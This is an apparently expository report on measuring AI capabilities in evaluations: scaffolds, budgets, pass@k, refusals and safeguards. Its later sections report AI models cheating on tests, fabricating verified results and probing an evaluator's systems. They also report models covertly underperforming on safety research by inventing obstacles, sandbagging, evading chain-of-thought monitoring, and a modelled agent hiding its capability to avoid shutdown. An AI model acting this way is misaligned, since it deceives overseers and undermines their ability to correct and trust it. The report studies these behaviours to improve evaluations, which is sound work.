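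OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat full-length video games but scored 7.8% on the benchmark's simpler games. Puzzled, OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

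OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results with GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard score is still useful for comparing models on equal terms. The higher score is the relevant one for estimating capability, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its products and any competent user could turn them on. Comparing one model's Standard score with another model's higher score is meaningless. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, two scores that came from different harnesses.

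Losing its earlier reasoning hurt the model's performance on these games far more than METR's plain scaffolds hurt performance on software tasks, if they hurt it at all. It is therefore reasonable to look for anything the scaffold deletes, truncates or hides from the model before spending weeks on refinements.

### Token and compute budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators limit how many an agent may use in one run. If the limit is too low, the agent fails tasks it could have finished. Under METR's 2024 protocol, the computing budget should be at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $400 in labour, so the agent's budget should be at least $800.

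The argument for such a generous budget is that a company would pay an agent as much as a person for the same work, and might pay more if the agent were faster. But at $800 a run, six runs of each of the 31 longest tasks in METR's second suite would cost about $150,000, and any of those tasks that take people more than eight hours would need an even larger budget. A larger budget also doesn't help an agent that submits its first answer and stops, so the evaluator should check how much of the budget the agent used.

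Reasoning effort is a related setting. Higher levels generally improve performance but cost more, and the size of the improvement can depend on the scaffold. For GPT-6 Astra, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness, where there was almost no room left to improve.

### Repeated attempts

Instead of giving the agent one long run, the evaluator can let it try many times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

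$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, because the probability that all sixteen fail is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

| Success rate per try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

Evaluators call this measure pass@k. It overstates what the agent can deliver unless something can pick out a successful try. If the user has to choose one of the sixteen answers at random, the chance of getting a good one is still 10%.

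Most real checkers fall between perfect and useless. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and the model answers correctly in about ten of every 100 tries. The checker then accepts nine correct answers and 18 incorrect ones. An accepted answer picked at random will be correct only a third of the time, and further tries won't help, because they add correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion. If the checker accepts only 1% of incorrect answers, the chance of selecting a correct answer after sixteen tries rises to about 74%. Improving the checker can therefore help more than making more attempts.

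Some AI R&D work has a nearly perfect checker. If the task is to make a program run faster without changing its output, the evaluator can time every version and keep the fastest. The main danger is noise, since the best of many noisy measurements will look better than it is, so the winning version needs a fresh measurement. Choosing a research direction has no such checker, so a high pass@k on research ideas would mean little. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts where the relevant threat would allow them too, as with coding. Otherwise the evaluator can use a weaker method, such as best-of-n, in which a rule or another model picks one answer, or self-consistency, which takes the most common answer.

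The formula also assumes that every try at a task has the same, independent chance of success, so it is a mistake to apply it to an average over different tasks. Suppose an agent averages 10% because it has a 20% success rate on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Sixteen tries would then solve about 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, instead of the 81% that the formula gives. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some long tasks and always failed others, which suggests that this matters in practice.

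An agent might do better than the formula predicts if it learned from its earlier tries. But results from a complex board game designed to test this ability suggest that current systems struggle to learn from experience (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### How the time budget changed the ranking on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, directly compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning research problems. It includes data from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. METR gave each solution a continuous, normalised score.

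With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts from which METR kept the best, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they made quick early gains, but the experts benefited more from additional time. Testing only at two hours would have led an evaluator to the opposite conclusion from testing only at 32 hours about who was better.

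RE-Bench is no longer difficult for the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates calculated from METR's published run logs.

| Model | Share of RE-Bench runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These are pass-or-fail results for single runs, so they are not comparable with the continuous scores from 2024. The first two models in the table were in the original study, where the best agents beat experts at two hours despite very low pass rates. They could do so because the study gave partial credit, kept the best of several tries, and compared the agents with people who had barely started.

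The rates don't rise steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 passed 35% of its runs and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25%, both below the older GPT-5. With only seven problems, this could be chance, but METR treats a new model seeming worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as using tools, as a warning sign. If a new frontier model did badly on RE-Bench now, a faulty setup would be one of the first explanations to consider.

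### Several agents working together

Several copies of a model can plan, criticise each other's work or divide up a task. METR's Triframe scaffold is a small-scale example. Before every action, one copy gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

Having copies of the model review each step gives it more chances to catch an error before the error does damage, but this uses many more tokens per step, and the copies are likely to miss the same mistakes. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which uses this kind of review, while Opus 4.5 did better in a simple loop. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, the evaluator should compare a group of agents with a single agent that gets the same total budget, including repeated attempts. Otherwise the group may do better only because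 it used more compute.

### Fine-tuning

METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 shows that further training can greatly improve a model's score. METR gave several versions of the model 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its agents. The version trained only to predict text solved 5% of them. A version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions and use tools solved 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, which chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

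The 25-point gain suggests that laboratories could underestimate unfinished models when they test them. An early version with no training in tool use could fail nearly every task and still be close to the finished model in underlying ability. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version. Released models have already had this kind of training, so their remaining gains are probably smaller.

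Fine-tuning can correct habits that prompts can't, but most outside evaluators lack access to the model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts. METR had to use OpenAI's restricted fine-tuning service and thought that full access might have given much stronger results. Training on tasks similar to the test can also teach the model new skills, and the score then reflects what the model could learn with modest effort. A safety assessment may need that measurement, but evaluators should disclose that the score includes this learning. Evaluators can also use training to remove sandbagging, though this raises other problems.

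### When to stop

METR lets evaluators stop tuning when they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with every other major type of failure. They may also stop once they have dealt with the top five causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. This keeps the work manageable for a small team, which METR thought could complete an evaluation in about a month with a few million dollars. But the second condition lets evaluators stop while the score is still rising, so they should report which condition they met.

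METR's protocol also includes a more demanding test of whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. Evaluators must declare that they know of no easy way to improve it, but they don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untested ideas would work. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by letting another team try.

A standard way to show that gains from a larger token budget have flattened is to plot the score against tokens used, counting runs unfinished at each point as failures. When METR did this for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off at the limit of eight million tokens. METR then repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. The second measurement was necessary because an agent short of tokens may rush its answers just before the limit, which distorts the end of the curve.

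A score that plateaus as one setting is increased may not be the model's limit. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% to 62.7% across the three highest effort levels. Someone who varied only the effort level might have concluded that the score would level off well below 100%, but changing the harness raised it to almost 100%.

An apparent plateau may also be noise. With one run on each of 50 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so three changes that each added three points could easily look like no progress. Running the old and new setups several times on the same tasks reduces this noise, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

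METR tells evaluators who want to show that a model is below a danger threshold to repeat the whole set of tasks until the 95% interval falls below the threshold, or else to treat the model as above it. Checking after every round and stopping at the first favourable result raises the chance of false reassurance above the 5% that the interval implies, so METR requires a statistical correction for stopping early.

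Nobody has established how much elicitation effort is enough. In a 2025 call for proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy listed the returns to further elicitation as an open question, along with how to measure the human effort involved.

### Tuning to the test

Tuning on the held-out tasks produces the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose an evaluator tries five scaffolds on the same 50 held-out tasks and reports the best score. If all five have a true success rate of 40% and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 48% on average. In practice the errors will partly overlap because the tasks are the same. This makes the inflation smaller, but it still grows with the number of scaffolds. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the scaffold on the development set and running only that one on the held-out tasks.

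Hints can have a larger effect than luck. In the RE-Bench task with scrambled embeddings, much of the difficulty is in working out what is wrong with the network. Prompting the agent to look for scrambled embeddings would raise its score without showing that it could diagnose the fault itself. It would be legitimate to prompt the agent to test its solution before submitting, because that advice helps on almost any task.

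METR says that a much higher score on the development set than on the held-out set may be a sign of overfitting. If tuning raises the development score from 30% to 60% but the held-out score only from 30% to 35%, most of the improvement was specific to the development tasks. Overfitting can also make a model look weaker than it is, if habits that help on the development tasks lower its scores on other tasks. METR therefore suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version of the agent. If this version does better on the held-out tasks, the extra tuning did harm. But the evaluator has then used the held-out tasks to choose between agents, and should confirm the result on new tasks.

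## Refusals, low effort and cheating

Even a well-tuned agent can fail a task that its model can do if the model refuses it, stops too soon or takes a forbidden shortcut. Unlike a sandbagging model, it may not be trying to hide its ability. The evaluator can change whatever seems to have caused the behaviour and rerun the task.

### Refusals and safeguards

A refusal can come from the model or from software around it. Companies train models to decline harmful requests, and some also use classifiers, programs that look for dangerous content and block it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes both for a family of three models, the strongest of which is GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sol and one of the smaller models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations and can stop an answer partway through. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially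 harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can also obstruct harmless work, and it lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI designed these barriers mainly for cybersecurity and biology threats. There is little public evidence that models refuse ordinary machine learning tasks, but some AI R&D work, such as debugging a program's memory or testing a sandbox, could accidentally set off a cybersecurity filter. METR's time-horizon suite also includes explicit cybersecurity tasks.

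False alarms affect long tasks the most. Suppose a classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each of an agent's responses. A task that takes ten responses then has about a 10% chance of at least one block, while a task that takes 100 has about a 63% chance. If a single block ends the run, the classifier will barely affect scores on short tasks but will stop most attempts at long ones. The results would look like those of a model that can't handle long tasks.

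Some refusals are easy to find because the model says that it won't help. Blocks by software outside the model show up in the transcript as an answer that breaks off, an error message from the model provider's server, or an empty response that the scaffold passed on as if the model had written it. The evaluator should also check which model produced each response, because if the setup switches to a weaker model after a block, part of the score comes from the weaker model's work. Partial refusals are harder to spot, because the agent may do the harmless steps and leave out the rest without saying so.

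The most direct test is to run the same tasks on a version without safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. Evaluators ask for such access because a company's own researchers may work without the public safeguards, and outsiders may find ways around them. The score with safeguards still helps estimate what ordinary customers can do.

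A company may have to train a model further to remove its refusals, and that training could change other abilities too. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the model before and after the training on tasks that no safeguard would plausibly affect. If scores also differ on those tasks, the safeguards don't explain the whole gap between the two versions.

### Low effort and misread instructions

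Agents sometimes stop while they still have useful work to do and budget left. OpenAI tests for two behaviors that can cause this. One is asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no rule requires it, which OpenAI describes as a form of task avoidance. The other is promising to keep working in the background, or to report back later, without the means to do so. A chat user can tell the model to go ahead, but in an unattended evaluation nobody replies, so the run ends and the grader records a failure.

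GPT-5.6 Sol promised to do work in the background much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Habits like this can change from one model to the next, so a newer model may score higher even if it has no new technical skill.

An agent may also misread an instruction. If the task is to "make this training script faster", an agent could reduce the number of training steps, which would save time but produce a worse network. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the instructions said about quality. One way to check is to show the instructions to a person who has not seen the grader and ask what they would hand in.

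For each of these problems, the test is to change the instruction or the incentive and rerun the task.

| What the transcript shows | What to change before the rerun |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for permission and stops | Tell it that nobody will reply and that it may proceed |
| It promises to finish later | Tell it that the run ends when it stops working |
| It submits early with most of its budget unspent | Tell it how much budget remains and that a better result earns a higher score |
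| It solves a different problem from the one the grader checks | Rewrite the unclear sentence, without hinting at the solution |
| It declines the task | Explain who authorised the work, or use a version without safeguards |

The evaluator should run the old and new instructions the same number of times. Suppose the agent passes four of 20 runs with the old instruction and ten of 20 with the new one. If the change had no effect, a gap at least this big in either direction would still appear about one time in ten, so this result is only weak evidence of an improvement. A clear improvement over more runs would show that the original failure came from poor elicitation.

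Telling an agent to persist may make it cheat more. OpenAI observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, and suspects that part of the cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort. These effects could be stronger when the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the task, emphasised sustained persistence. An evaluator who uses such a prompt to correct low effort should therefore count cases of both low effort and cheating before and after the change.

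### How evaluators detect cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* classes both breaches of a task's explicit rules and shortcuts outside its scope as cheating, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. AISI studied its cybersecurity tests, in which the agent must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The agent may attack that system but not, for example, the software that runs the test.

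Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. The tasks involved hacking, where a model can easily go from allowed attacks to forbidden ones, so the rates may differ on AI R&D tasks.

AISI found the attempts by having a language model read each transcript and flag suspicious actions. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it against cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. People also review the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results.

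Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the forbidden action. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. AISI raises this possibility because models often acknowledged an action but described it as allowed. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in coding work, saying that the model tended to assume it could do anything the user had not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

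The task can also be flawed. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its tests so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The incident was serious, but the model's failure on that task is not evidence about its hacking ability, because it had no legitimate way to succeed. When an evaluator finds cheating, it is worth checking that an honest solution was possible.

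### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much cheating can affect a measurement of AI R&D skills. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model before its public release, along with the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, and answers to questions about risk. The chain of thought was especially useful for this model because it can reveal why an agent took a suspicious action. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of models' reasoning because it lacked full access.

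METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR ran the model on its second time-horizon suite and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

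METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and shows only that the remaining data could not set an upper limit.

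### Why each scoring rule is biased

An invented example shows what each rule assumes. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of similar length. It passes 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats in 40. The evaluator wants to know how often it would have passed if it had always followed the rules. Let *h* be the share of honest passes, *c* the share of cheating runs, and *q* the proportion of those cheating runs that the agent would otherwise have passed. Its honest success rate is then

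$$p = h + cq$$

Here *h* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.4, but nobody has observed *q*. Each scoring rule amounts to a guess about it.

| Rule | Implied value of *q* | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure | 0 | 30% |
| Discard cheating runs | *h*/(1 − *c*) = 0.5 | 50% |
| Count cheating as success | 1 | 70% |

Counting cheating as failure makes the score too low if the agent could have honestly solved any of the tasks it cheated on. METR's 11.3 hours is therefore probably a cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, although undetected cheating could have inflated it.

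Counting cheating as success inflates the score unless the agent could have solved all of those tasks without cheating. It also makes human working time a poor measure of what the agent did. A task may take a person 16 hours because they have to design and debug a solution, but an agent that finds the answer in a hidden file skips most of that work. The 270-hour figure is therefore not evidence that the model can do 270-hour projects, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also points out.

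Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done as well in them as in the rest. If the agent cheats only when it gets stuck, most of the discarded runs are really failures and the score comes out too high, whereas if it cheats mainly on tasks that it finds easy, the score comes out too low. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

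The gap between 11 and 270 hours is so wide partly because the horizon comes from a fitted curve. For example, if a hypothetical model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheats as successes raises the 45% to 65%, the horizon rises to about 150 hours. An increase of 20 percentage points on the long tasks therefore makes the horizon more than 13 times as long, and far longer than any task the model attempted.

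METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The figures depended heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it scored those runs. The prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks may also have influenced how often the model cheated.

### How METR still ruled out fully automated research

Despite this, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

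The time horizon alone could not support this conclusion. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, but the other two figures would put it far ahead of both. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. Those models had not fully automated AI research, so a model at about their level was unlikely to do so.

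This argument is reasonable but depends on information from the company whose model was under test. If cheating or contaminated training data had also affected the other benchmarks, their agreement would be weaker evidence, although those faults usually make a model look too strong. The trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because a jump would be a departure from the trend. The argument also works only while the best existing models are well short of full automation. As they approach it, showing that a new model is no better than its rivals will become less reassuring.

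OpenAI's own results supported the same conclusion. It gave its models 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which is below "Critical".

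METR could rely more directly on the time horizon in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to help show that the model was a small step beyond its predecessor.

### Does a cheating run show inability?

Cheating is arguably a sign that the model could not do the task. An agent that knows how to solve a problem has less need to look for the answer, and if the transcript shows several failed attempts before the shortcut, inability is the most likely explanation. An agent that cheats also has not delivered the work. OpenAI describes an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known target value. A laboratory that wanted that calculation would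 have been no better off than if the model had failed, and might have been worse off if nobody had checked.

An agent that could do a task honestly may still cheat because cheating can be easier. Training rewards models for passing tests, so they may learn to pass by whichever route is fastest. AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall as models became more capable, which would be surprising if models cheated mainly because they lacked the skill to do the task honestly. This is weak evidence because it compares different companies' models, and AISI thinks training methods strongly affect cheating rates. Extracting a hidden answer may also take considerable technical skill, even if it is not the skill the task was meant to measure.

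The evidence that an agent can't do the task is strongest when it cheats after running out of honest ideas, and weakest when it cheats straight away. METR's standard rule suits a public chart because it gives models no credit for cheating. In a safety assessment, it can make a capable model look weak, so the evaluator should also report the score under the other two rules.

A better solution is to close the loophole, state the rule and repeat all attempts at the affected tasks, including the honest ones, as with spurious failures. In the example with 100 attempts, the honest success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the agent passes 42 runs honestly, fails 53 and cheats in five after the repair, the range narrows to 42% to 47%, and the choice of scoring rule makes little difference.

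If the agent keeps finding new loopholes, the range stays wide. Whether this cheating is a limit on its capability depends on how well its users can check its work. A laboratory that can easily reject false results may still get useful research from a model that often cheats.

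## Behavioural signs of deliberate underperformance

Clearer instructions can correct low effort, and closing a loophole can show what a cheating agent can do honestly. A model that is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, may keep failing after both changes. Evaluators can look for sandbagging using only the model's answers, scores and written reasoning, so outsiders without access to the model's weights can do it too.

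### Evidence that models sandbag

The early demonstrations of deliberate underperformance date from 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models could underperform on selected tests when told to. Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal to pursue, and some underperformed strategically without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) cites both results. The first result matters most if a developer wants its own model to look weak. The second is more troubling for an evaluator who trusts the developer, but because the researchers supplied the goal, it doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

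Much of the 2026 evidence also concerns what models can do when instructed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag undetected in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Transformer quotes the company as writing that if the model tried this covertly in a real evaluation, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

The closest thing to spontaneous sandbagging comes from a report OpenAI published in November 2026 on what it called covert underperformance. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes much of it. OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra added unnecessary prerequisites to safety research tasks, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched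 to another model. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests from employees' everyday coding work, Astra's chain of thought contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. The rate for capabilities requests was 0.11%.

Some of this underperformance was clearly deliberate, but it happened during real work and its purpose is uncertain. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence deployment decisions or strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model had left out of its chain of thought. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggested that the model finds some of these tasks suspect but doesn't want to refuse openly, which would make the behaviour a kind of disguised refusal. An evaluator would still get a low score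 from a model that could have done better, and the transcript would contain no refusal to explain it.

### Changing the stated purpose or consequences

An evaluator can give the model the same tasks while varying what it is told about the consequences of its score. For example, the evaluator could tell the model in a randomly chosen half of the runs that a high score will lead to restrictions, and in the other half that the score will have no consequences. If the model does worse when told about restrictions, it is more capable than its performance in those runs showed.

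OpenAI used a similar design to study Astra, but varied the apparent purpose of the work. Its researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

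The researchers then removed runs in which the model had given some sign of reluctance. The figures are from IT之家.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Excluding explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also excluding stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Refusals and stated decisions account for little of the gap, so searching the transcripts only for those would miss most of it. The last row suggests that ethical doubt was related to the rest. It doesn't prove that doubt caused the drop, because removing so many runs may also have changed the mix of tasks. The gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which fits its view that excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

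The higher score is more useful for estimating capability, since both versions required the same skills. Scores might also be somewhat lower on an AI R&D evaluation presented as a test for dangerous capabilities, although that framing differs from safety research. Rerunning the tasks as ordinary engineering work would help show whether this happens.

Detecting a small gap takes a lot of data. If the true rates are 10% and 16%, an evaluator would need about 490 independent items in each version for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing tasks reduces this number, but items from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, which increases it.

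A gap in scores between the two versions can also have an innocent cause, because a model may check its work more carefully when told that the result matters. Using several wordings for each consequence helps separate the effect of the consequence from the effect of a particular phrase. If there is no gap, the model may be honest, or it may have disbelieved both statements or recognised both versions as tests.

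### Comparing a score with its prediction

Scores on related tasks give a rough idea of what a model should achieve. Suppose earlier models' coding test scores predict their scores on a research suite with a typical error of eight points. A new model is predicted to score 60% but scores 38%, a shortfall of 22 points, or 2.75 times the typical error. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution, a shortfall at least this large would happen about 0.3% of the time.

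Real errors are less regular than deliberate ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run of a task that its predecessor had always failed, so a prediction based on the predecessor would have been useless. A broken grader or a truncated prompt would also produce a large shortfall, so these are worth ruling out first.

Evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy across levels of difficulty, as Van der Weij and colleagues proposed. An honest model usually does worse as questions get harder, so a model that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind should be investigated further. This pattern is only a reason for suspicion, because honest models have uneven skills too. A normal pattern doesn't rule out sandbagging either. In a UK auditing game, models trained to sandbag imitated weaker models well enough to defeat score-based detection methods.

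The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbags rests on this kind of comparison. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), thezvi noted that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on high-level biology tests. His best explanation was that it detected an evaluation and was less inclined to do well, consciously or not. The passages he quotes from OpenAI's system card support the narrower claim that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and a greater ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

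Those findings make sandbagging more plausible, but the biology scores are weak evidence of it. In outside tests of the model, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and regressions. OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which could have lowered some biology scores without any attempt to hide ability. On AI R&D, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, so it was not relying on a low score there. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company to reach that level.

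### Fewer right answers than chance

A multiple-choice test can sometimes reveal that a model is able to answer questions it gets wrong. Somebody who guesses at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. To do much worse, they need to know something about the right answers and avoid them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 12 right, where guessing would give 25 on average. The probability that a guesser gets 12 or fewer is

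$$P(X\le 12)=\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{100}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{100-k}\approx 0.00103$$

or about one in 970. Less extreme scores are much weaker evidence: a guesser gets 16 or fewer about 2% of the time, and 20 or fewer about 15% of the time. The number of tests matters too. If an evaluator gives 50 such tests to models that are only guessing, there is about a 5% chance that at least one result will be as low as 12.

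The calculation assumes each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Shuffling the options ensures this, whichever letter the model prefers. Without shuffling, a model that always chooses C will score below chance on a test where C is rarely correct. An honest model can also score below chance if the answer key is wrong, or if the questions exploit a misconception the model has learned. Once the evaluator has ruled these out, a score of 12 out of 100 is strong evidence that the model had information about the right answers and did not use it to choose them.

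A score at or above chance does not show that a model is honest. As Cacioli points out, even people who are faking rarely score below chance, so checking for below-chance scores misses most of them.

Cacioli tried the method on three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, which are far weaker than current frontier models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once after being told to underperform. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

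The reasons for this differed between models. The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi. They were able to avoid right answers, since their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and 3% in some subjects when they were told to pick the least likely answer, but "underperform" did not prompt them to do so. Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but by choosing options from the middle of the list, with E and F making up about 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by almost 33 percentage points.

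The options in these questions had a fixed order, so Llama's preference for E might have reflected where the question writers had put the tempting wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,000 questions and moved the options to new positions. Llama chose E for 51.2% of its answers before the change and 49.9% afterwards. It got 72.1% of the rearranged questions right when the correct answer was at E, but only 4.3% when it was at A. An evaluator who saw only the questions with the answer at A might have thought Llama was deliberately avoiding the right answer, when it was favouring E.

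The result was less clear for individual questions. Llama chose the same letter before and after the rearrangement on 37.3% of them, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following positions. Its preference was therefore stable overall but did not determine every answer.

Comparing the answer letters a model chooses with those it chooses under normal instructions would have exposed Llama's underperformance. The check is easy to run, but only one of the three models in the second study complied with the instruction, and nobody knows how often the check would wrongly flag honest models. More capable models may also underperform in ways unrelated to answer position.

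None of this carries over to most AI R&D evaluations. If the task is to repair a neural network or make a training program faster, a model that doesn't know how will almost always fail and score zero. A model that fails on purpose can't score lower than that. Some continuous scores can be negative, for example when the agent makes the program slower, but an honest agent can do that by mistake.

An evaluator could write two-choice questions about the same work, such as which of two code changes would make training faster. A score far below 50%, the score expected from guessing, would suggest that the model knows the right answers and is avoiding them. It would not show that the model could complete an eight-hour project, which requires much more than recognising a good change.

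### A statistical test for a series of scores

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a test that doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions. They imagine a misaligned agent that takes a series of tests, on which a higher score means more dangerous behaviour. The agent wants high scores for their own sake. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If the total stays below the threshold, the agent can act without supervision for a further *T*′ steps. Its expected reward at any point in the evaluation is

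$$v = \nu + P_{\text{surv}}\,T'\mu$$
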